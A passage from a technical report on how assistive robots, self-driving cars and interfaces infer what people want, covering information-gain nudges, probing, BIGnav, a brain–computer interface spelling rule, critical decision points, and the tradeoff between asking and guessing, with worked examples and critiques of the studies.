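where P(m | s) is the chance of that action averaged over all the goals. The expected fall in entropy is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, with each pair of goal and action weighted by its probability:

I(s) = Σ b(g) Σ P(m | g, s) · log₂[P(m | g, s) / P(m | s)]

The first sum runs over goals and the second over measured actions. In horizontal mode, every ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which gives the value of zero mentioned at the start.

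In vertical mode with even odds, "up" and "down" each have an average probability of 0.5. For a user who wants the upper cup, the inner sum is

0.9·log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53

The lower cup gives the same figure by symmetry, so the next command provides 0.53 bits of information. The change in entropy confirms this. The belief starts with 1 bit of entropy, and either command moves it to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.47 bits, a drop of 0.53.

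Other situations give other values:

| Active mode | Height of the hand | Belief in the upper cup | Value of the next command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | midway between the cups | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Vertical | midway between the cups | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| Vertical | midway between the cups | 0.9 | 0.21 bits |
| Vertical | above both cups | 0.5 | 0 bits |

The third row shows that the value falls as the agent becomes more certain, because it has less left to learn. The last row shows that position matters too, because a user whose hand is above both cups will press "down" for either one. Vertical mode therefore reveals nothing until the hand has come down to a height between them.

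The value also depends on the person, because P(m | g, s) comes from the interface model described earlier, which Gopinath and colleagues calibrate for each user. In the example, 10% of commands are misleading, and slips account for 2 of those 10 percentage points, so a perfect interface would raise the value from 0.53 to about 0.60 bits. For a user whose commands point the wrong way 25% of the time, the value would be only 0.19 bits.

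Gopinath worked through a case with three goals on a grid. In vertical mode, the best positions were level with one goal, with another above and the third below. From there, "up" indicates the goal above, "down" indicates the goal below, and a switch to horizontal mode indicates the level goal. The mode switch therefore counts as evidence, although the 2020 method ignored it. At positions beyond the outermost goals, the user would do the same thing whichever goal they wanted, so the measure was zero.

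The zeros cause a practical problem. If the hand is far above both cups, every position the agent can reach in one move is equally uninformative, and it has no reason to prefer any of them. Gopinath and colleagues therefore subtract the expected distance to the goal:

D(s) = I(s) − λ·Σ b(g)·‖g − q‖

Here q is the robot's position and λ sets the weight given to distance. When no nearby position is informative, the agent now moves towards the likely goals, which will often bring it to an informative position. With this term, a nudge also usually makes some progress on the task.

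Like Υ, the distance term depends on units. Gopinath and colleagues set λ to 1, so one unit of distance counts as much as one bit. If the unit is a centimetre, bringing the hand 1 cm closer counts for a full bit, the most any command could reveal about which of two cups the person wants. If the unit is a metre, the same movement counts for a hundredth of a bit.

In 100 simulations with 3 to 30 goals, the state that D(s) ranked best was always the one with the largest expected gap between the two leading goals. This shows that the two ways of scoring a state agree when both rely on the same user model, but real people may not behave as that model predicts.

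The model assumes that, apart from random errors, users take the shortest path with the fewest mode switches. Someone in vertical mode should therefore use it before leaving, because coming back later takes extra switches. Participants in the 2020 study often left immediately. If half of users do so regardless of which cup they want, the next command in vertical mode gives 0.27 bits of information instead of 0.53, and the agent would overestimate the information gained from a nudge by a factor of about two.

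### Taking turns

The user and the 2022 agent take turns, and the user goes first. During the user's turn, the agent updates its belief after every measured action and blends in its help. After the first command, the agent takes its turn as soon as the user has sent no commands for about 1.5 to 2 seconds, so the user doesn't have to press a request button.

The agent then compares the entropy of its belief with a threshold κ:

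- If the entropy is above κ, the agent moves the robot, changes the mode, or does both, to reach the most revealing situation in the neighbourhood.
- If the entropy is at or below κ, the agent moves the robot part of the way towards the most likely goal and leaves the mode alone.

When it has finished, the turn goes back to the user.

Suppose κ is 0.6 bits. At the start of the two-cup example, the entropy is 1 bit, so the agent's first turn would be a nudge into vertical mode. If the user then sends "up", the entropy falls to 0.47 bits and the agent moves towards the upper cup on its next turn.

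This threshold can conflict with the blending rule. For two cups, that rule gives the agent its maximum of 80% control once the leading cup's probability passes 0.6, where the entropy is still 0.97 bits. If κ is lower than that, the agent can be too uncertain to act in its own turn but certain enough to overrule the user in theirs.

Gopinath and colleagues give two reasons for having the user and the agent take turns. When both move the robot at once, users find it hard to tell which part of the motion came from the agent, but during the agent's turn they can watch what it does alone. Turns also let users rest, which matters with a tube that requires constant breath control.

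But the rule also hands over control when users pause for unrelated reasons. They can rest for as long as they like before the first command of a turn. After that, stopping for two seconds to swallow or catch their breath gives the robot control, and the protocol does not let them interrupt the movement that follows. This is harmless when the robot is a dot on a screen, but users would need a way to stop a real arm holding a fork near their face.

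### Nine people with a breath tube

Gopinath and colleagues tested the protocol with nine people but did not report their ages or whether any had an impairment. Participants used a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot on a screen. The robot had separate modes for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and there were three or four possible goals. Each person did the two calibration tasks described earlier, then 48 trials, for 432 trials in total.

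In half of the trials, the agent followed the protocol and searched for revealing situations among the robot's immediate neighbours on a ten-by-ten grid, so each nudge was small. In the other half, the comparison agent moved the robot towards the most likely goal by a random distance within the same neighbourhood. If several goals tied for most likely, it moved the robot towards their average position.

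| Measure | Nudging agent, relative to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Mode switches by the user | fewer (p < 0.01) |
| Turns taken by the user | fewer (p < 0.001) |
| Share of the trial spent operating the robot | lower (p < 0.001) |
| Completion time | shorter (p < 0.05) |
| Agent's share of control while helping towards the right goal | higher (p < 0.01) |
| Share of time spent helping towards the right goal | no significant difference |
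| Success | 93.05% against 90.2% |
| Reported workload | 32.75 against 34.45, not significant |

Unlike the 2020 results, these include a time saving. The difference in success is about six trials out of 216. The p-values are approximate because the test assumes independent observations, but the same nine people supplied the data for both conditions.

In one trial, the true goal and another goal had equal probabilities until the agent nudged the robot. The probability of the true goal then rose sharply during the user's next turn. Gopinath and colleagues chose this trial to illustrate the mechanism, so we can't infer from it how often a nudge worked so well.

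The averages are harder to interpret because the study counted only the mode switches that users made themselves. The nudging agent could also switch modes, while the comparison agent only moved the robot. Users may therefore have switched less partly because the nudging agent did some of the switching for them. That helps someone using a breath tube, but it would do so even if the agent's switches revealed nothing about the user's goal.

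The agent's larger share of control is closer to evidence of better inference. But with four goals, that share rises from zero to its maximum as the leading goal's probability rises from 27.5% to 30%, so a small improvement in inference can look like a large one. The average share also excludes every moment when the agent was helping towards the wrong goal.

I think the study's main limitation is the agent it compared with the nudging agent. That agent moved towards the likelier goal even when its lead was slight. If a user wants the lower cup but the agent gives the upper cup a probability of 0.55, it lifts the hand and the user has to bring it back down. The nudging agent may have won partly because it made fewer of these mistakes. The study is decent evidence that nudging is better than acting on a weak guess, but it doesn't compare nudging with waiting or with asking the user which goal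 they want. Adding an agent that stays still, and another that switches to the mode most useful for the task, would show how much of the gain comes from information about the user's goal.

On average, participants rated the nudging agent higher for working out where they wanted to go, but rated the comparison agent higher for helping them move towards the goal, even though trials with the comparison agent took longer. A likely reason is that the comparison agent's movements look like help, whereas a nudge may look like a detour. The benefit of a nudge comes only in the next turn, when the agent's assistance gets stronger, and a user may not connect the two.

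Gopinath and colleagues recommend more training so people know what to expect. They also suggest letting users decide how far the agent may move the robot during its turn. Larger moves could reduce the number of turns, but would feel more like the agent taking over.

### Work since 2022

No replication of either user study seems to have been published by October 2026, nor does the larger study with motor-impaired people that Gopinath and Argall had planned. Later work cites the idea but mostly takes other approaches. *Point and Go* (2025), for example, cites the 2017 paper but tries to make mode switching more intuitive by changing the reference frame in which the user steers. The learned controllers that Farhadi and colleagues review aim to remove explicit mode switches, which would leave an agent able to choose a revealing position but not a revealing mode.

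*Legible Shared Autonomy* returns to the original direction, with the robot moving to show the user which goal it has inferred. At each step, the robot picks the movement that maximises a weighted sum of the legibility measure L and progress towards the goal. The paper reports that people understood the robot's belief better and put in less effort than with standard shared autonomy, in a simulation with 20 participants and a test with 15 participants on a real robot arm.

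This could also help with inference, although the method isn't designed for that. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that the user wants the upper cup. The user may take a while to notice the mistake if the agent moves diagonally, but moving straight up makes it obvious and gives the user a reason to send "down" immediately, which shows which cup they want. A designer could combine the methods, using nudges while the agent is unsure and legible motion once one goal seems most likely.

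All of the methods from 2017 to 2022 take the list of candidate goals as given, and Fu and colleagues stress that the choice of this list is critical. Suppose the user wants a spoon that lies straight ahead to the right, but the agent's list contains only two cups. The agent switches to vertical mode to find out which cup the user wants, and the user, who doesn't need that mode, switches straight back to horizontal. Wanting either cup doesn't explain that switch well, but an agent that kept "something else" among its candidates could count it as evidence that the goal isn't on the list.

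## Provoking revealing behaviour in driving, cooking, games and screen interfaces

An agent can switch a user's control mode only if the two share the controls. It doesn't share controls with a driver in the next lane or a cook across the counter, but it can learn what they want by probing, which means taking an action that people with different goals or traits react to differently.

In the two-cup example, switching the interface into vertical mode is a nudge because it changes the commands the user can give. Moving the hand towards the upper cup to see whether the user objects is a probe. At the silence rates given earlier (90% of users who want the upper cup stay silent for a step, against 40% of those who want the lower one), the user's reaction to the probe gives 0.21 bits of information about which cup they want. A command in vertical mode gives 0.53 bits, and switching modes doesn't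 move the hand towards a cup that half of the users don't want.

### A car that edges into the next lane

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, worked out how a self-driving car could plan probes. The car wants to know whether another driver is attentive or distracted, and keeps a belief b about it. At each moment, it chooses the steering and acceleration that maximise

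E[H(b₀) − H(b_N)]

which is the expected fall in entropy over the next N steps. This is the quantity the assistive robot used to choose a mode, now applied to the car's own movement. If attentive and distracted drivers would both carry on as before, the movement is worth nothing. If 80% of attentive drivers and 20% of distracted ones would slow down for a car edging into their lane, it is worth 0.28 bits.

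The planner needs a driver model to predict these reactions. Sadigh and colleagues recorded people in a driving simulator and inferred a reward function from their driving, with terms for staying in lane, making progress and avoiding other cars. They then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. For each movement the car might make, the planner computes the response that would maximise each type of driver's reward. After observing the real response, it updates the belief with the Boltzmann model described earlier, using reward in place of cost.

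The planner's model of distraction is odd because it assumes that the other driver knows the car's whole plan in advance. Its distracted driver therefore sees everything and just cares less about crashing. A real distracted driver would notice the car late and might then brake hard. The planner also treats attentiveness as fixed, although a car edging in may make a distracted driver look up.

The car doesn't pursue information alone. Its full objective adds a weighted reward for its ordinary driving task, which includes avoiding collisions, and Sadigh and colleagues set the weight by experiment. In simulation, three behaviours came out of this objective:

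- On a highway, the car nudged into the other driver's lane. Attentive drivers slowed down or sped up to avoid it, and distracted ones kept their speed.
- With the other driver behind it, the car braked slightly to see whether they would keep a safe distance.
- At an intersection, it inched forward to see whether the other driver would slow down.

The comparison car only avoided collisions and updated its belief from what it happened to see. The probing car ended with a more accurate belief for both types of simulated driver, while the comparison car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones and vice versa. This was a favourable test because the simulated drivers followed the same model the planner used. Sadigh and colleagues also tested real drivers, distracting some with phones, and report that probing again identified the driver's state significantly more accurately.

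The passive car may be too weak a comparison, because it waited at the intersection and gave the other driver nothing to react to. A car trying to reach a destination would eventually have to enter the intersection, and would learn something from the other driver's reaction without having planned to. Testing a third car that planned only to reach its destination would show how much deliberate probing adds.

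The model also leaves out drivers who see the car and refuse to give way. Such a driver will hold their speed, just as a distracted driver would. The right response to both may be the same, since neither will make room, but a car that treats the stubborn driver as distracted will predict their next move badly.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) treats probing as part of a broader argument for planners that account for a car's effect on other drivers. Such planners can coordinate with those drivers, whereas cars that treat them as moving obstacles are safe but defensive and hard for people to interpret. Later work has mostly kept the same basic approach. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports better results than passive learning in simulated driving, though it uses a hand-designed probing objective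 and assumes that drivers don't adapt to the car.

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a merging car that classifies drivers as aggressive, neutral or cooperative. The car chooses probes that minimise the expected entropy of its belief, subject to a limit on how bad the worst outcomes are on average. In the paper's illustration of a merge, the belief moves towards "aggressive" during the probe, then towards "neutral" once the driver has adjusted their speed. A car that kept its initial belief would have overestimated the danger this driver posed.

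*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) extends the approach from one person to several. Groups make each probe potentially more informative, because several people may react to it at once. But they also react to each other. If a robot car brakes and the two cars behind it slow down, the second driver may have seen only the first driver's brake lights. An agent that counted both reactions as independent evidence of attentiveness would make the same mistake as one that counts a single glance thirty times. (Whether it is acceptable to do any of this to people who never agreed to it is a question for later.)

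### Information against progress

Sadigh and colleagues expected that a robot arm using their method would deliberately commit to one goal to see whether the user approved or objected. The robot in Brooks and Szafir's *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy* (2019) instead reduces its uncertainty by moving to states where the operator's input is informative, and it balances these moves against ones that advance the task. In this report's terms, the information-gathering moves are contextual nudges rather than probes, because the robot learns from the operator's next command and not from a reaction to the move itself. Once the robot has worked out the goal, it can finish the task autonomously, according to the University of Colorado's *Shared Autonomy for Teleoperation*.

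The two aims often lead to the same movement, as when the hand starts far above both cups and moves down. They conflict if the agent already gives the upper cup a probability of 0.8. The direct path keeps the hand above that cup until it arrives, so the user will press "down" whichever cup they want. If the hand dips a little below the upper cup's height, a user who wants that cup has to press "up", so the next command gives 0.36 bits of information. The dip is a short detour for the four users in five who want the upper cup, and they will experience it as the robot overshooting.

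### Maps that jump to the most informative view

A robot has to travel to an informative position, but a screen can show any view at once. Liu, D'Oliveira and colleagues (2017), in *BIGnav*, used this for finding places on large maps. Normally, people pan and zoom until the target appears. BIGnav (Bayesian information gain navigation) treats each pan or zoom as evidence about the target, updates its belief over all the places on its list, and jumps to the view from which the next command should be most informative. For each possible view x, it computes

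I(x) = H(Y | x) − H(Y | Θ, x)

where Y is the next command and Θ is the target. The first term is high when the software can't predict the command. The second is low when it could predict the command if it knew the target. Both terms are needed, because someone pressing buttons at random would be very hard to predict but would reveal nothing. This is mutual information again, written in a form that is easy to compute.

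In Liu and colleagues' worked example, a user wants island 8 in a row of 50. The software assumes that 90% of pans and zooms are correct and that people never miss a target they can click. All the islands are equally likely at the start, so the initial entropy is 5.64 bits.

| Islands in view | User's command | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | "left" | 4.65 bits |
| 9 and 10 | "left" | 3.36 bits |
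| 4 and 5 | "right" | 2.70 bits |
| 7 and 8 | click on island 8 | 0 bits |

The opening view divides the islands roughly into thirds, so that "left", "right" and "zoom in" are about equally likely. For the next view, showing two islands is more informative than showing six, because two are few enough to click, and a user who clicks neither has ruled both out for certain. Across 200 simulated searches, the software needed 3.3 commands on average.

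Sixteen people aged 24 to 30 then used a mouse to reach a marked target among 50 places on a two-dimensional map. Circles around the target always showed its direction and distance, so nobody had to search for it. The distance ranged from about a thousand target widths (a difficulty of 10 bits) to about a billion (30 bits).

BIGnav was 22.3% faster than ordinary panning and zooming at 25 bits and 35.8% faster at 30 bits. When some places were more likely targets than others and the software was given the probabilities, the speed advantage at 30 bits rose to 40%. The number of commands fell much more, from 28.1 to 4.4 at 25 bits and from 34.5 to 5.8 at 30 bits. On average, each BIGnav command reduced the entropy by 0.88 bits. With the ordinary controls, 40.4% of commands did not reduce it, and the rest reduced it by 0.26 bits.

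At 25 bits, people issued 84% fewer commands but saved only 22% of the time, so each command took about five times as long. Liu and colleagues attribute the long waits partly to the view jumping without animation, which meant people had to work out where they were before they could respond. Fewer, slower commands are of little use to someone with a mouse, who can make a quick series of small movements with almost no effort. They could be very helpful to someone using a sip-and-puff tube, for whom every command is an effort, although the study didn't include such users.

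BIGnav did badly with nearby targets. At 10 bits it was slower than the ordinary controls, and it needed more commands than at most of the longer distances. The target often came into view early, but the software had not yet identified it and moved it out of view again to gather more information. Some participants became frustrated and started giving arbitrary commands. This undermines the inference, because the software still treats those commands as 90% reliable.

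Half of the participants still preferred BIGnav. In a follow-up with a map of Europe, where the software used city populations as its initial belief, one person suggested using BIGnav for long jumps and ordinary controls once the city was in sight, which seems right. A fixed list of 50 places also limits the method, because if someone were looking for a village that isn't listed, the software would repeatedly move the view to a city.

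### Comparing a displayed guess with the target

BIGnav's users gave ordinary map commands, but a brain interface that can distinguish only two mental states has no such set of commands, so the user and the software have to agree on what each signal means. *A Feedback Information-Theoretic Approach to the Design of Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Omar, Akce and colleagues, 2011) presents a rule for this that is mathematically optimal and simple enough for a person to follow.

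Suppose someone wants to spell "I like reading", and the screen shows the software's current guess, "I like recx". The user imagines moving their left hand if their sentence comes before the guess alphabetically, and their right hand if it comes after. Here the two first differ where the user's sentence has "a" and the guess has "c", so the user imagines moving their left hand. An EEG cap records the signal, and a classifier decides which hand the user imagined moving, with some chance of error.

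The software gives every possible sentence a place on a line from 0 to 1, in alphabetical order, with likelier sentences taking up more of the line. It always displays the sentence at the median of its current probability distribution, so that "left" and "right" are equally likely. If the error rate is 20%, a "right" multiplies the probability of everything to the right of the displayed sentence by 1.6 and everything to the left by 0.4. The first sentence shown is at 0.5, and one "right" moves the median to 0.69. A perfectly reliable signal would have moved it to 0.75. Noisier signals produce smaller steps, and later answers can correct earlier mistakes.

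With this rule, each answer gives 1 − H(ε) bits, where ε is the error rate and H(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. No other question with two possible answers gives more information at the same error rate. At a 10% error rate, each answer gives 0.53 bits, the same as in vertical mode for the two cups, because that is also an even choice with 10% errors.

Nine able-bodied people aged 20 to 30 used the interface to spell and to draw paths like those a wheelchair might follow. Each path was made of short arcs, and the user compared the guess with the intended path by judging which one turned left first.

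| Measure (successful tasks only) | Spelling | Drawing paths |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the signal | 71% | 82% |
| Average information rate | 6.7 bits a minute | 15.2 bits a minute |
| Best information rate | 17.2 bits a minute | 39.8 bits a minute |
| Best output | 6 characters a minute | 12.5 arcs a minute |

The sentences were, if anything, slightly more predictable than the paths, so predictability can't explain why spelling was slower. Omar and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to see which of two curves bends left than to put two phrases in alphabetical order. Raising accuracy from 71% to 82% more than doubles the information in each answer, from 0.13 to 0.32 bits.

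This exposes a weakness in the claim of optimality, because the proof assumes that the error rate is the same whatever the screen shows. Under that assumption, the best guess is the one that divides the probability evenly. If people make more mistakes when the comparison is hard, a less even split that is easier to judge may provide more information. For example, a 70 to 30 split provides 0.46 bits at a 10% error rate, while an even split provides 0.28 bits at a 20% error rate.

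Some attempts also failed outright. To keep the computation manageable, the software permanently fixed the start of a sentence once its probability passed 99.5%, and the user couldn't undo a wrong one. Omar and colleagues say wrong starts passed this strict threshold because the classifier can be biased towards one hand and its error rate drifts with the user's state of mind. Both make the software's probability estimates overconfident.

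### Critical decision points

A screen can show users a direct question about what they want, but a robot cooking with someone has to arrange the situation so that the person's next step reveals it. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) look for critical decision points, which are states where people with different goals would do different things next.

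For each goal, the robot has a bank of policies, meaning different ways a person might pursue that goal. Averaging over the bank gives the probability π_g of each possible next action if the goal is g. The disagreement at a state s is

M(s) = Σ D(π_g, π_h)

where the sum runs over all pairs of goals g and h, and D is a distance between two probability distributions. A state is a critical decision point if M is above a threshold. One possible D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the two cups, it gives 0 in horizontal mode and 0.8 in vertical mode. When order matters, as in cooking, M also depends on the history of actions.

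The robot reaches such states by planning a few turns ahead:

1. It builds a tree of possible futures, alternating its own actions with the person's likely replies, which it predicts from the goal it currently thinks most probable.
2. It scores the end of each branch for progress on the task and for how informative the person's behaviour would be.
3. It takes the first step of the branch with the best combined score, watches what the person does, updates its belief and plans again.

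Suppose a robot is helping a person make either a salad or a stew, which share most of their ingredients, and it cannot tell which. The robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients, which helps with either dish, whereas putting the lettuce in a bowl would be wrong half the time. With the shared steps done, the person's next step must be specific to one dish. When they put the kale in the pan, the robot can infer that they are making a stew.

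### What the cooking planner minimises

The planner picks the branch with the lowest cost

J = λ₁·C + λ₂·M

where C is the task cost and M stands for informativeness. Taken literally, this would steer the robot away from disagreement, which is the opposite of what Ghose and colleagues intend. The explanation lies in how they compute M for the cooking task. They call it a dissimilarity but calculate it as a cosine similarity between two beliefs, one based on the person's past actions and one on the imagined future actions. This equals 1 if the two beliefs match and is lower the more they differ. If the belief is 0.5 and 0.5, a future that leaves it there scores 1 and a future that points to 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.78, so minimising favours the future that would change the robot's mind.

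That settles the direction, but it means that the cooking planner uses the change in a belief rather than using disagreement between policies directly. A large change doesn't always make the robot more certain. A belief that goes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.22, better than the informative future above, although the robot ends up exactly as uncertain as it began.

The task cost also has a sign problem. It measures how general an action is by how often the policies for all the recipes would produce it. Adding it to a cost that the robot minimises would penalise general actions, which the robot is supposed to prefer, so the software presumably inverts it.

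Ghose and colleagues also tested the two terms separately, and the results make the sign of M harder to determine. With generality alone, the robot predicted the recipe well but wasted steps. With the belief term alone, it wasted fewer steps but predicted poorly. A robot that sought futures contradicting its current guess should do roughly the reverse. The belief-only result looks more like a robot choosing futures that agree with its guess, which minimising a true dissimilarity would produce. The published formulas don't show which version ran, but the test suggests that taking the shared steps did much to reveal the goal.

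### Thirty recipes

The cooking simulation had 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. The person and the robot took turns, one action each, with the person going first. Ghose and colleagues trained a neural network to turn a sequence of actions into a belief about the recipe, using 10,000 valid sequences for each recipe. It named the right recipe for 83.86% of held-out sequences. The planner looked four actions ahead and considered only the five most likely actions at each step.

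They compared the method with three others. Information-gain maximisation adapts Sadigh and colleagues' driving method to the kitchen. Bayesian Delegation infers which task each partner is working on and helps with the most likely one. The third was their own earlier version of critical decision points, which ignores past actions. An ideal run took 18.7 steps on average.

| Method | Extra steps | Extra steps as a share of the ideal run |
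|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 4% |
| Information-gain maximisation | 7.02 | 38% |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 51% |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 59% |

With the new method, the robot usually made its first correct guess within the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. The timing of the first correct guess makes every method look better than it is, because a robot can name the right recipe early by luck.

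The gap between 0.70 and 7.02 doesn't show that disagreement is a better measure than information gain. Without history, the disagreement method did worse than information gain. The full method adds both the history and a preference for general actions, and its belief term is also a kind of belief change. The information-gain robot was instead rewarded for acting on its likeliest goal, so in a kitchen it might fetch an onion for someone making a smoothie. The natural next test would be to give it the same preference for general actions. Bayesian Delegation was also at a disadvantage, because it was designed for partners who work at the same time, and here they took turns.

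The simulated cook also simplified the problem by never making a mistake, changing recipe or pausing. The team's work on changes of recipe, described earlier, relaxes the assumption that the cook sticks to one recipe.

In two demonstrations with a real robot arm, one of the researchers played the cook. For a kale and tomato smoothie, the new method took one extra step, compared with seven for both information gain and the version without history, and ten for Bayesian Delegation. For a nut and chocolate parfait, it took three extra steps, partly because the robot fetched strawberries and blueberries for a similar parfait with fruit. Information gain and the version without history each took eight, and Bayesian Delegation took ten. The researcher knew how the planner worked and described each action aloud so that the robot didn't have to recognise it by sight, which made them about as cooperative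 a partner as the robot could have. The demonstrations show that the system runs on hardware, but they show little about how other people would respond to it.

### A hider with a secret route

The same idea can work against someone who wants to hide their goal from the agent. Ghose and colleagues had a seeker robot chase a hider robot around a room with obstacles. The hider follows one of several secret routes. If it sees the seeker, it detours to evade it, then returns to its route. Each robot sees only through a forward-facing camera.

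The seeker often loses sight of the hider, so it can't rely on a history of actions. Because the room is small, it can be divided into a grid and the disagreement can be calculated for every cell in advance. A cell is critical if its disagreement is at least 4. The informativeness cost is the distance from the hider's predicted position to the nearest critical cell.

The seeker first lets the hider see it, and the hider detours towards a critical cell. The seeker then moves out of view, and the hider resumes its route. The hider's turn at the critical cell shows which route it is following, so the seeker can head it off.

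In four simulated rooms, each with six to eight possible routes, this seeker caught the hider faster than one that explored at random and one that only tried to get closer. The pursuing seeker kept entering the hider's field of view and causing more detours, which gave it no information about the route. In a real room, with five trials for each of six routes, the new method took 27 time steps on average, while random exploration took 39 more and pursuit took 24 more.

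A researcher steered the hider in the physical trials too, following a route assigned from the seeker's own list. So although the game is competitive, nobody was trying to outwit the seeker. A person who understood the tactic could deliberately turn the wrong way at the critical cell, or wait there until the seeker gave up. Because the seeker's model doesn't account for bluffing, it would treat the false turn as strong evidence.

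Neither of the other seekers tried to stay out of sight, which may account for some of the advantage. A comparison with a seeker that stayed out of sight but ignored critical cells would show how much the cells contributed.

### Disagreement or information gain

The two measures can recommend different actions because information gain, unlike disagreement as defined, depends on the belief. If the two-cup example also has a spoon, to the left of the gripper and level with the upper cup, a user who wants the spoon presses "up" 90% of the time in vertical mode, like one who wants the upper cup. In horizontal mode, the user needs to press "right" for either cup and "left" for the spoon. Detours over obstacles don't affect horizontal commands, so only the 2% of interface errors remain.

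| Mode | Disagreement | Information gain, all three equally likely | Information gain, spoon ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 1.92 | 0.78 bits | 0 bits |
| Vertical | 1.60 | 0.48 bits | 0.53 bits |

At the start, both measures correctly favour horizontal mode, because one command will probably show whether the user wants the spoon. If the command shows that they don't, the system only needs to find out which cup they want, and horizontal mode can't reveal that. Information gain then favours vertical mode. Disagreement still favours horizontal mode, because it still counts how well a command would separate the cups from the spoon, even though the spoon has been ruled out.

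The problem grows with the number of goals. Thirty recipes make 435 pairs, and once the robot has narrowed the recipes down to two, only one pair matters. The other 434 can still dominate the sum. An earlier driving method maximised the smallest distance between any two hypotheses. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026), a study of lane changes, raises the related objection that distances between pairs capture only part of the information gain.

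Information gain is a poor way to choose a mode when the agent's belief is wrong. Suppose the user wants the spoon, but the agent has lowered the spoon's probability to 0.001, perhaps after a few slips. The agent then expects a command in horizontal mode to provide only about 0.005 bits, so it chooses vertical mode. The user presses "up", and the agent becomes confident that they want the upper cup. More presses won't correct this, because a user who wants the spoon is as likely to press "up" as one who wants the upper cup. If the agent had used disagreement instead, it would have stayed in horizontal mode, where two presses of "left" raise the spoon's probability from 0.001 to 0.71.

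Ghose and colleagues argue that information gain can lead a robot to explore whatever it is uncertain about, even where that won't reveal the person's true goal. Disagreement is safer while the belief is unreliable, and a robot can compute a map of it in advance. Information gain is better once the agent has good grounds for ruling goals out.

A simple compromise is to multiply the distance for each pair of goals by both goals' probabilities, and to keep every probability at or above, say, 0.05. With the spoon at that minimum and the cups sharing the rest equally, horizontal mode scores 0.05 and vertical mode 0.20, so the agent chooses vertical mode to find out which cup the user wants. The minimum also makes a mistake easy to correct. If the user switches the hand back to horizontal mode, a single press of "left" raises the spoon's probability from 0.05 to 0.72.

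## Whether to ask, nudge, guess or hedge

While an agent doesn't know which cup the user wants, it can do one of several things:

- Wait: let the user steer, and update the belief on whatever commands arrive.
- Guess: head for the cup it considers most likely.
- Hedge: move in a way that serves both cups, which here means moving right.
- Show its guess: display the cup it favours and carry on unless the user objects.
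- Nudge: switch to vertical mode, so that the next command separates the cups.
- Ask: put a query to the user, such as "The upper cup? Puff for yes, sip for no."

Some of these strategies only postpone the choice. Hedging, for example, works until the hand is directly between the cups. It also lengthens the path. If one cup is 10 cm to the right and 10 cm up, and the other is 10 cm to the right and 10 cm down, reaching the upper cup by moving right and then up takes 20 cm, compared with 14.1 cm in a straight line.

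### What a prompt is worth

A prompt, meaning a nudge or a question, pays when it lowers the expected cost of error by more than the prompt itself costs:

min_a Σ b(g)·C(a, g) − Σ P(y)·min_a Σ b(g | y)·C(a, g) > c

Here a is the agent's action, such as grasping the upper cup, and C(a, g) is its cost when the user wants g. The user's response to the prompt is y, and c is the cost of the prompt. The first term is the expected cost of acting on the current belief, and the second is the expected cost of acting after the response. Decision theorists call the difference the value of information.

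Suppose a wrong grasp is as bad as having to give 10 ordinary commands. After a nudge, the user gives one command, which points to the wrong cup 10% of the time. A question takes as much effort as three commands, because the user has to listen, think and respond, but only an interface slip, which happens 2% of the time, can spoil the answer. If the two cups are equally likely, the expected loss, measured in commands, is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for guessing, 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 for nudging, and 3 + 0.02 × 10 = 3.2 for asking.

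| Cost of a wrong grasp | Belief in the upper cup | Guess | Nudge | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 11 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 5 |

At even odds, guessing has the lowest expected loss if the loss from a wrong grasp is below 2.5, nudging does if it is between 2.5 and 25, and asking does if it is above 25. The same agent might therefore guess about the first centimetre of a movement, since the user can easily reverse it, but nudge before closing the gripper and ask before tipping a cup of hot coffee.

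The last two rows show why choosing nudges by mutual information alone can waste the user's effort. At a belief of 0.9, a nudged command still provides 0.21 bits, yet nudging does worse than guessing at either nudge penalty because no single command can improve the decision. An "up" confirms the guess, and a "down" only brings the belief back to 0.5, where the upper cup is still as good a choice as the lower one.

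### Answers and commands

The user answers questions through the same breath tube that garbles their commands, but both sides have agreed what an answer means. When the agent interprets a command, it has to allow for the 8% that are detours. Answers don't include detours, so the agent only has to allow for slips, which a calibration task can measure directly.

Collecting more commands doesn't make up for this. Suppose the agent stays in vertical mode until one direction leads by two. If errors were independent, that would take 2.4 commands on average and leave a 1.2% chance of choosing the wrong cup. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong grasp, the total would be 3.7, which is lower than the total for asking. But if each detour lasts at least two commands, as supposed earlier, the chance of error stays near 8% and the total is about 10, twice the total for asking.

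Questions can also fail. A beginner who confuses puffs with sips will give the wrong answer every time. Someone who wants the spoon has no correct answer to "upper or lower?", and offering "neither" requires a third signal that the interface can distinguish from the other two.

In their work on critical decision points, Ghose and colleagues add that people may be unable to speak, or busy with another conversation, and that some goals take many questions to identify. A person who says they want oatmeal still hasn't said whether they want it with milk or water, or which toppings. These are good reasons to steer people towards choices that reveal their goals, but most concern speech, so they apply less to a yes-or-no question that the user can answer with one breath.

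### Asking when the answer matters

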